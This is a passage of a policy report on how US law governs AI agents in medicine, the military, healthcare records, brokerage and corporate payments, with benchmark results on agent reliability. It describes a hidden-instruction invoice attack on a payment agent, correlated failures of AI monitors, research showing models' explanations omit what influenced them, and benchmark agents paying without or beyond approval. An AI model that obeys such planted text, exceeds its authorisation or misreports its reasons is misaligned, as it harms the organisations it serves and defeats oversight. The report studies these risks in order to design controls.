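The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI count as a prescriber under federal drug law if the state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill went to a House committee and has not become law. A similar bill from 2023 lapsed, and this one will too unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

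Even if the bill passed, each state could still refuse to let AI prescribe, so it would change less than its critics might fear. It would mainly help a state like Utah, whose waiver does not lift the federal requirement for a licensed practitioner. Some states may act first. ABC News reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

A broader federal law could override state limits, but Congress has so far resisted one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told other officials to draft legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so Illinois's ban stands unless a court or Congress removes it.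 The ban is more vulnerable to being overridden than ordinary medical licensing laws, because those apply to everyone and were not written with AI in mind.

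## What does US military policy require of AI agents?

The Pentagon wrote its own main rule on autonomous weapons and can change it without asking Congress, whereas legislatures set most of the limits on who may practise medicine. The Pentagon's rule does not require a person to approve each use of force. It also does not cover most of the generative agents that the armed forces are adopting, because they are not weapons.

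### What "human judgment" means

The rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) The department first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it with the current version in January 2023. The directive binds the whole department but is not a statute. The law of war also applies, regardless of the directive.

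The directive's central requirement is that the people who command or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", an omission that was deliberate according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). US diplomats explained at the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgement changes with the environment in which a weapon operates.

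According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, a person must at least assess the situation and decide to deploy an autonomous weapon, which can then operate by itself. The service adds that "human judgment" does not mean a human in the loop.

US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but officials have often described the policy as stricter than it is. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a person to authorise an engagement at some point. He was "simply wrong", according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Five years after Pelini's remarks, a defence official told the news outlet NOTUS that, under the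 directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may describe what the armed forces do, but the directive does not require it.

The United States seems to be more cautious in practice than its policy requires. Just Security gives the example of a drone called the Altius, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. The chief executive of Anduril, the American company that makes it, said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether it attacked. There are no reports of the United States deploying fully autonomous weapons for attack, although the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so.

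### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may track them, decide when to fire and steer itself to them. An *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. Some autonomous weapons are *operator-supervised*, meaning a person can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. This is close to human-on-the-loop oversight.

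A lot depends on what counts as a specific group. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may attack them one by one, since nobody selected those tanks individually.

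The directive also requires a weapon to end an engagement or get more input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area its commander intended. This is an approval trigger, so even some autonomous weapons are only conditionally autonomous. How useful the trigger is depends on the limits the commander chose. Drones confined to one valley for ten minutes would soon have to stop or get operator input, while drones with a whole province and a day to search it might never need to.

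### The senior review

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (putting it into operational use), unless it is exempt. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

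At the first review, the officials check the design, the test plans, the risks to people and objects that are not targets, and a preliminary legal opinion. At the second, they need evidence that operators can exercise appropriate judgement with the finished weapon and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. These reviews work like the gates Hsu proposed for banks.

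Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against attacks that are very fast or involve many weapons at once;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

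The two defensive exemptions also cover only weapons aimed at equipment. A warship's gun can therefore shoot down incoming missiles without the senior review and without a sailor approving each shot, because there may be no time for approval. A drone that selects enemy soldiers as targets by itself is not exempt from the review.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the testing duties or the requirement for human judgement. Outsiders can hardly check how this works, because the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it will not discuss the review of particular weapons (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The number of weapons the reviewers have refused is not public.

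### Testing

The testing duties cover every weapon under the directive, including those exempt from the senior review. The armed forces must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour its designers did not anticipate. They must also test any changes made after the first operational tests, to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off.

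The directive does not require weapons to be error-free. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It notes that a weapon could otherwise achieve the lowest possible risk by never engaging anything.

A weapon that relied on a language model would need a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets changed so much that they fell outside the earlier approval. The model's supplier may release a new version every few months, and it would be hard to show in advance that the new version chose targets in much the same way as the old one. The FDA has the same difficulty with medical devices.

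### Agents outside the directive

The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines and, most importantly for agents, autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Some invented examples show where the boundary falls:

| What the AI does | Does the directive apply? | Must a person approve each action under it? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders spare parts for trucks | No, because it is not a weapon system | No |
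| Breaks into an enemy's computer network | No, because it is a cyberspace capability | No |
| Recommends targets to an officer, who orders the strikes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Guides a missile to tanks that an operator selected | Yes, without the senior review | A person must select the target or group |
| Shoots down missiles aimed at a warship while sailors monitor it | Yes, without the senior review | No |
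| Searches an area for enemy tanks and attacks them | Yes, with the senior review | No |

The third row matters most, because it describes what the Pentagon increasingly wants agents to do. The directive mentions finding and prioritising targets, but as functions of a weapon. An agent that runs on a headquarters computer and sends a list of targets to an officer may not be part of any weapon. Just Security considers it unclear whether the directive covers such agents. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. A lawyer could already argue that it does, because the directive takes its definition of a weapon system from the Pentagon's military dictionary, which includes a weapon's "related equipment". It would still be better to clarify the text before a strike goes wrong.

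According to NOTUS, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran, which began in February 2026. In the first days of the war, US forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that their data, reportedly out of date, labelled as a military facility. NOTUS does not establish that AI caused the mistake. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer who approves a target from a list will not catch an outdated label unless someone checks the building again.

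Agents outside the directive are still subject to the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. One requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. However, the office in charge of putting the principles into practice had filled only three of its ten posts for this work by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete two months later.

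### Agents for battle and for the office

The department's leaders have meanwhile been pushing for more agents. In a strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set up seven flagship projects, two of which directly concern agents. Agent Network develops agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it). Enterprise Agents is meant to produce a standard method for building and deploying agents for office work. A third project, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models.

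The strategy does not specify which steps in the kill chain an agent may carry out alone. "Execution" could mean firing a weapon, in which case the directive would apply, or just passing orders between units. The strategy does make clear that the leadership prioritizes speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release.

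Software generally needs an authorisation to operate before it can run on a military network. Specialists assess its security, then a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. An agent that schedules aircraft maintenance on an unclassified network would normally need a further decision before it could run on a secret one. Because the authorisation concerns security, an official could approve an agent that acts alone or refuse one that asks permission for everything. But the process can keep an agent off a network for months, so it may be a bigger obstacle in practice than any rule about human judgement.

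Hegseth's strategy treats these authorisations as potential "blockers". It calls for more reciprocity, in which one part of the department accepts an authorisation that another has granted. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements that are not in statute. The board could therefore shorten the procedure but not cancel the department's legal duty to protect its information systems. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, but the board probably could not waive the directive's senior review on its own, because the directive reserves such waivers for the deputy secretary and the strategy does not mention the directive.

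Separate Pentagon procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum does not specify whether the new version should be looser or stricter. The update must respect the chain of command and fit four general policies: adopting AI faster, adapting commercial products, ensuring that systems work and can be controlled, and holding people accountable.

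The memorandum's definition of "controllability" is the best clue to how much autonomy the White House would accept. A system is controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action as needed. An agent could meet that definition without anyone approving its actions beforehand. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but the passage that does so covers only the protection of free speech, privacy and other civil liberties. As in finance, someone can be accountable for an action without having approved it.

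Observers disagreed about the memorandum's likely effects. EPIC, a privacy group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw it as part of a move towards caution. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried that a hurried revision could cut testing short or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement, and asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce those risks (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less concerned, telling NOTUS that its drafters had made it adaptable to new technology and that the armed forces want weapons they can rely on.

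The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the January 2023 version probably still applies. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without releasing it, but that would be a change, since it cleared the current one for public release.

### The defence bills

Congress could make some of these policies law through the annual defence bill. The Senate's version would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, to track people or groups in the United States whom the Constitution protects, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS reports. It would also write some of the directive's tests for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving such weapons to Congress.

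If the bill passed, the Pentagon could no longer drop the human judgement requirement by rewriting its own directive. But the bill does not explain what that judgement involves, so the department would still have a lot of freedom to interpret it. The bill's ban on planning attacks without human judgement could matter more for agents than the directive does, because it would apply to planning software even if it doesn't count as a weapon.

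The Senate's nuclear clause would partly replace an older safeguard. The June memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its "associated guidance". That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A separate policy statement in a 2024 defence act still holds that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out such decisions. As NOTUS describes it, the Senate clause would stop AI from making the decision but would not clearly stop an agent from being the only source of a warning the president relied on.

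The House version, which its Armed Services Committee approved on 5 June, would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive but goes into less detail, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. When the association compared the two versions, each had passed only its committee, and the association was uncertain whether the Senate's new rules on autonomous weapons and military AI would pass the full Congress. Both chambers must agree on one text before a president can sign it, and provisions often disappear at that stage. The Senate bill largely supports the Pentagon's plans to use more agents.

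### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic concerned whether a company that supplies AI may limit its autonomy when the government's own rules do not. It developed in this order:

1. The January strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic, whose model the military was already using, wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.
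2. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, although the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Such designations are meant for suppliers whose products could expose the government to sabotage or spying.
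3. Anthropic went to court. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.
4. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.
5. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

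The two rulings reach opposite results, but both can stand because they concern separate designations. The appeals court's ruling was still in force in mid-November, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), so Anthropic was still subject to the designation that court upheld, despite winning in California.

The government's case starts from democratic authority. Voters elect a president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what is lawful. If a company can forbid a lawful operation, it has a power over the military that nobody gave it. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS also said that responsibility for using AI lawfully lies with the operator and the chain of command, and it seems fair that those who are responsible should decide. In practice, a supplier might also switch off or alter a model during a war, and commanders could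 not plan around a ban on "autonomous weapons", a term with no agreed definition.

Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A product's maker often knows its weaknesses best, and other regimes rely on that knowledge. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a bank to follow its supplier's instructions, although the Act does not cover military systems. "Any lawful use" also offers less protection than it seems, because US policy allows autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can change its own directive. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from another company without labelling the first a security risk.

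The worry about a supplier switching off a model is a good reason to demand a copy that the military controls and the company cannot change remotely, but it does not show that a contract should never restrict how the military uses that copy. The June memorandum requires that, without the government's approval, no company be able to disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system on which a mission depends. It also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not expressly ban such limits, but the "any lawful use" clause in the January strategy leaves little room for them.

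A supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard on its own, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that accepts its terms. Only the Pentagon, Congress or a treaty could set a limit on autonomous weapons that applies to every supplier.

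## Which access and record-keeping rules limit agents?

The Pentagon's security authorisations can keep an agent off a network, although they have nothing to do with human judgement. American hospitals, brokers and listed companies face similar limits under the HIPAA rules on health data, the record rules for brokers and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These rules govern who may see data, who may handle money and what an organisation must be able to prove afterwards, but they do not require a person to approve what an AI system does.

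### An agent that searches patient records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) led to two sets of binding federal rules. The Privacy Rule limits how hospitals, clinics and insurers use identifiable health information, and the Security Rule covers how they protect it in electronic form.

Suppose a hospital holds records on 400,000 patients. A diabetes nurse asks an agent to find everyone who is overdue for a kidney test and to draft a reminder to each of them. Five requirements apply:

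- *Minimum necessary use.* The hospital must make reasonable efforts to use only the information the job needs. The agent needs test dates, diagnoses and addresses, but not psychiatric notes.
- *Access control.* Only "persons or software programs" with access rights may reach the data, according to the rule's text in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*. The hospital therefore has to decide what the agent may open.
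- *Unique user identification.* Each user must have a name or number by which the hospital can track them.
- *Audit controls.* The hospital must record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data, as D3rx's *HIPAA Technical Safeguards (45 CFR 164.312)* summarises the standard.
- *Contracts with suppliers.* A company that handles patient data for the hospital must first sign a contract that limits what it does with them.

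The hospital could meet all five while the agent works overnight and nobody watches.

The minimum necessary rule is hard to meet when an agent searches patient records. An agent that opens charts one at a time might read 400,000 of them to write 900 letters. A hospital can avoid this by having the agent query the database for only the 900 names and addresses, so that the language model never receives the other patients' data.

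It is less clear whether the agent needs its own user name. The access standard mentions software, but the Security Rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access", which may not include a program. A hospital might conclude that the agent can use the nurse's login. The log would then record the agent's activity under the nurse's name, and nobody could tell which of them had opened a record. The audit duty is therefore a good reason to give the agent a separate user name, even if the identification duty does not strictly require one.

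Opening a patient's record without a good reason can break the rules even if no patient is harmed. In 2023 Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State agreed to pay $240,000 after a federal investigation into reports that 23 security guards had used their logins to read patients' records. An agent with no motive to snoop could still open as many records if it had a broad login and a vague task.

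The contract rule can stop an agent that the other four rules would allow. If the agent sends charts to a model on another company's servers, that company is usually a "business associate". Its contract with the hospital must require it to protect the data, report breaches and hold its own subcontractors to the same terms, and the company must also comply with the Security Rule directly. An agent that chooses its own tools might send a chart to a translation website that has no contract with the hospital. That would probably be a violation even if a nurse had approved the translation, so the hospital should limit the agent to a fixed list of services.

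### The delayed Security Rule update

In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a much stricter Security Rule. Under the current rule, some safeguards, including encryption, are "addressable", which means an organisation can use an alternative or document why the safeguard is unreasonable for it. The proposal would make nearly all of them compulsory. It would also require organisations to keep an inventory of their technology, which the department expected to include AI software that handles patient data.

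The department has since postponed the final version from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists it as a "long-term action", according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that it was previously at the "final rule stage". The new date is an estimate, not a deadline, and the existing rule applies in the meantime, as Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) explains.

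The proposal may never become law. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported that more than 100 health organisations asked the department in December 2025 to withdraw it, partly because of the cost of complying. But the 2024 ransomware attack on the payment processor Change Healthcare, the largest breach of health data in US history, has kept up the pressure for stronger rules. Whatever the outcome, a hospital has reason to list its agents now, because it already has to analyse the risks to its patient data and can hardly do that without knowing which agents it uses.

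### What brokers must keep

The SEC's Rule 17a-3 sets out which records brokers must create, and Rule 17a-4 sets out which ones they must keep and for how long. Brokers must generally keep communications about their business for three years and their main ledgers for six. They can store electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or erase or with an audit trail from which they could recreate the original record. The trail must show when each change happened and, "if applicable", which individual made it.

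Those last words fit an agent badly, because an agent is not an individual. A firm would be wise to record the agent's identifier and the name of the person it was working for. Customer order records raise the same problem, because they must identify the person who entered each order for the customer. If an agent enters orders through a broker's login, the record names someone who did not enter them.

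It can also be hard to tell which of an agent's inputs and outputs count as records. An email to a customer about a trade plainly does. A broker's typed instruction to the agent to sell 5,000 shares probably does too, because the rule covers internal messages about the firm's business. The forty queries that the agent then sends to a price database look much less like messages. FINRA confirms that record-keeping rules apply when firms use generative AI, but it only suggests that monitoring "may include" storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version was used. A cautious firm will keep everything, at some expense, and will have to produce it if a regulator asks.

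Failing to keep required records is itself a violation. Since 2021 the SEC has fined dozens of firms for not keeping business messages that staff sent on personal phones, without having to show that the messages harmed any customer. An agent that contacts customers through a channel the firm does not archive would create the same liability, even if its advice was good.

### One agent that creates and approves a payment

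Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires the managers of companies listed in the United States to assess each year whether their internal controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify the accounts, and either can go to prison for up to 20 years for wilfully certifying a false report.

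Companies and auditors treat segregation of duties as a basic control, although the Act does not prescribe it. Under it, nobody should be able to both start and approve a transaction, or both handle money and keep the record of it. Theft then requires an accomplice, and a second person can catch honest mistakes.

A 1977 law requires listed companies to have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A general authorisation can be a standing policy, such as paying any invoice under $5,000 that matches an order. An agent could make payments under that policy without a person approving each one.

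Fraud becomes easier when one agent can both create and approve payments. Suppose a fraudster emails a company a forged invoice for $18,000, with instructions to the agent hidden in the file. If the agent can add the supplier, enter the invoice, approve it and pay it, the fraudster has to fool it only once. The accounts would still show that someone created the payment and someone approved it. A company can give an agent both powers by accident if a clerk and a manager each lend it their login, because the payment system will record the two logins as two people.

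#### Whether a second agent restores the control

A second agent could do the approving, but, like an AI monitor, it helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first agent's. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company receives 1,000 forged invoices and the first agent accepts 100 of them. If the second agent misses one forgery in ten, independently of the first agent's mistakes, the company pays 10. If both agents run on the same model, the second may accept most of the forgeries that fooled the first. If it accepts 80% of them, the company pays 80, and the second agent has stopped only 20.

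The second agent therefore needs a different model and its own login. It should also see the original invoice, not just the first agent's summary, although this exposes it to the same hidden instructions. Buying the two agents from different vendors may not be enough. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper that Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, published with a Cambridge research initiative in November 2026, warns that using different suppliers can hide reliance on the same models and identity services.

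An engineer who can rewrite both agents' instructions can create and approve payments, even if those duties are formally separate. The company would also have to split access to the instructions, so that one person proposes a change and another releases it.

Ordinary software may be a better second check than another agent. Many companies already match each invoice against the purchase order and the record of delivery, and hidden text cannot affect a program that only compares numbers. A person could then confirm the unusual cases, such as a new supplier or a changed bank account. Sarbanes-Oxley does not specify whether a second agent is an adequate check, so managers would have to convince themselves and their auditor that it is. If the check is weak enough that a material error could get into the accounts, they must disclose the weakness and cannot report that the company's controls are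 effective.

### A separate identity for each agent

All these duties are easier to meet if computers can tell an agent from the person it works for. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency whose security guidance many companies follow, mostly voluntarily, found that people often give agents their own passwords. NIST warns in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, that this leaves gaps in accountability, particularly for financial transactions and health information, where an organisation must be able to prove who did what. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

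Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that software presents to get access. Many agents carry a fixed key that works for months and opens everything in a service. Anyone who copies such a key can use it, and developers often leave keys in unprotected files. NIST prefers credentials that expire quickly and allow only a narrow range of actions. For the company that pays suppliers, this might work as follows:

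1. The company registers the agent under its own name and makes an employee responsible for it.
2. A clerk asks the agent to pay a $4,000 invoice. An identity system issues a token that lets this agent, on behalf of this clerk, create one payment of $4,000 to one supplier within ten minutes.
3. The agent presents the token. The payment system would reject a different amount or supplier.
4. The payment system records the agent, the clerk, the time and the payment.
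5. The token expires, so a thief who finds it the next morning cannot use it.

Most of the technology exists. OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets someone give an app limited access to an online account without sharing the password, can supply such tokens. Extensions to OAuth can tie a token to the agent that received it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from attackers.

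In May, cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, lists gaps in accountability and agents that gain excessive access among the risks. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the guidance describes compromised agents that approve payments or alter contracts while looking legitimate in the audit log. A log cannot show that an agent is working for an attacker if the agent had permission for everything it did.

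Customers' own agents are a harder case because, as NIST notes, a business has little control over how they identify themselves.

### The limits of least privilege

HIPAA's minimum necessary rule and segregation of duties both support least privilege, but that principle is hard to apply to software that chooses its own actions. In the draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need to take. They also ask what happens when an agent combines information that a user may see separately but perhaps not together. NIST received over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*) and published a follow-up on design principles in October (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity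 Management Systems*).

NIST warns against relying too heavily on starting an agent with narrow access and having it ask a person whenever it needs more. Attackers already send one login request after another until an impatient victim approves one, and an agent that keeps asking for access could teach its user to click "allow" without reading. An approval would then no longer prove that the user had agreed to the access. Narrow permissions can also fail because an agent looking for a way to finish its task may find and use a forgotten password. A company therefore has to remove old credentials as well as restrict new ones.

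The Dubai paper considers whether a firm controls intended outcomes as well as permitted actions, a distinction that the access rules mostly omit. For example, an agent with permission to pay suppliers can pay the wrong one without exceeding its permissions. Like the OCC, the paper ties risk to an agent's access and controls as well as to the model's capability. The DFSA states that the paper is neither guidance nor policy, so it puts no new duty on firms in Dubai.

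### Action logs and stated reasons

After a bad payment, investigators can look at the record of what the agent did and at its written explanation. The record is better evidence, provided the agent did not write it. A payment system logs a transfer because the transfer went through. The agent's explanation, like a model's explanation for refusing a loan, may not give the real reasons.

Experiments have shown that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic put hints in questions and found that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them in only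 about a quarter of the cases where it had used them. Companies have since replaced these models, and newer ones may disclose such influences more often, but an investigator still cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it gives the real reasons.

Booth and colleagues ask how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of both their actions and their intent. This is feasible for actions if the database or payment system keeps the log where the agent cannot edit it. For intent, tamper-proofing only guarantees that the agent's original statement is unchanged, and that statement may have been false.

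A log entry shows that an agent opened a chart at 2.14 a.m. but not whether it had a good reason. Logs that include prompts and results may contain patient data, in which case HIPAA protects them too and the hospital has to restrict who reads them.

The agent's explanation is still worth keeping as a lead. If the agent reports that it paid a new account because an email from the supplier gave new bank details, an investigator can look for that email in the system's record of messages the agent opened. If the email is there, the company has probably found the fraud. If not, the agent's explanation is wrong.

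## How often do agents err, and how well do people catch the errors?

In most tests published in 2026, the best agents fully completed between a fifth and just over half of realistic banking and clinical tasks. People who reviewed AI output often missed about half of its errors.

### Agents in a simulated bank

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models on 50 tasks, such as funding a loan or correcting a customer's fees, at two simulated banks. Half the tasks were single assignments. In the other half, the agent worked with a simulated manager who supplied information, approved payments and sometimes changed the instructions. Each model attempted each task eight times, and an attempt passed only if it met every requirement.

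OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did best on the single assignments, passing 55% of its attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the tasks with the manager, passing 44%. A bank would run the same kind of task every day, so it needs an agent that passes every time. Sol passed all eight attempts on only 8 of the 25 single assignments and 5 of the 25 tasks with the manager, and no other model did better on either. These rates are rough because there were so few tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for Sol's 55% runs from about 40% to 70%.

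Sol's failures clustered in certain tasks. If it had a 55% chance of passing every task, it would pass all eight attempts at a task less than 1% of the time. It passed all eight on about a third of the single assignments, failed all eight on another five, and had mixed results on the remaining twelve. A bank might therefore find some jobs that an agent does dependably, but it would have to test each job many times, because an agent can pass a task once and fail it on the next attempt.

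Some of the mistakes would have cost customers or the bank money. In one task, the agents charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts. They deducted the fees when calculating refunds, then charged them again. In another, Claude Opus 5.5 paid two suppliers a total of $32,800 in five of its eight attempts, although it was authorized to pay only $11,480.

Agents also broke the approval rules. Rupawalla checked nine tasks in which the manager had to approve a particular action and amount. In 41 of the 255 attempts where an agent went ahead, it had no approval or paid an amount other than the one approved. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon read that a revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800 when the manager had authorised only $43,650. Five of the 41 were less alarming because Sol paid $20.47 too little. xAI's Grok 4.7 followed the approval rules in all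 67 of its attempts, though it passed the fewest attempts overall. The other models' failures are another reason to have the payment system enforce approval triggers.

Rupawalla concludes that banks should not yet use unsupervised agents for financial work. Rupawalla's company, Arcanum Labs, keeps the simulated banks private so that developers cannot train their models on the tasks, but this makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Sol itself graded part of the work, although Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same pass-or-fail verdict about 98% of the time.

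The results were worse in *FINCOSMOS* (2026), which tested agents on ten financial tasks. None of the 150 sessions met all the requirements. Simulated users were satisfied with 20–33% of the sessions run by four agents, although each of those sessions had failed at least one compulsory check. A firm that judged its agent by customer satisfaction would have counted them as successes. The agents may have failed partly because the requirements were unfamiliar, since an agent could learn to solve all ten tasks from the benchmark's feedback.

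Banks and payment companies have published less about errors in real use. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), the payments company Stripe reports that each week it merges more than 1,300 code changes written by agents, after human review. At the Singaporean bank DBS, agents draft credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. These figures come from the companies themselves and measure use, not reliability. Judging errors from Stripe's figure would also require knowing how many changes reviewers rejected and how many merged changes later caused problems.

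### Agents with patients' records

Clinical tests show a similar gap between knowing the answer and completing the task. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford. Each agent worked in a health record system containing altered copies of real patients' records. It had to find the relevant data, decide what to do, place orders and write notes. GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts.

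GPT-5.5 rarely reached a wrong conclusion. More often it left out a detail, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Sometimes an agent wrote the correct action in its note but never placed the order. That mistake is particularly hard for people to catch, because a doctor who read only the note would think the patient was getting the treatment.

GPT-5.5 is no longer a leading model, but newer ones have the same weakness. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 made the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of the tasks, but it also asked every essential question and took every necessary action in only 28.8%. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 87.4% and 24.3%. A hospital that chose an agent by its diagnostic score would greatly overestimate what the agent could do unsupervised.

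*TeleMedBench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in online consultations. Each passed about 21% of cases overall, averaged over three trials. Both scored about 87% for the quality of the consultation, but for clinical decisions GPT-6 Astra scored 29% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 33%. The quality of the consultation was a poor guide to whether the clinical decisions were right, as user satisfaction was in the financial test.

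All of these benchmarks count a task as failed if any required part is missing, which is a stricter test than whether the agent would have harmed anyone. People would fail some of the tasks too. The pass rates are best read as the share of work that needs no correction, and the failure rates do not measure how often an agent would injure a patient.

### How small errors add up

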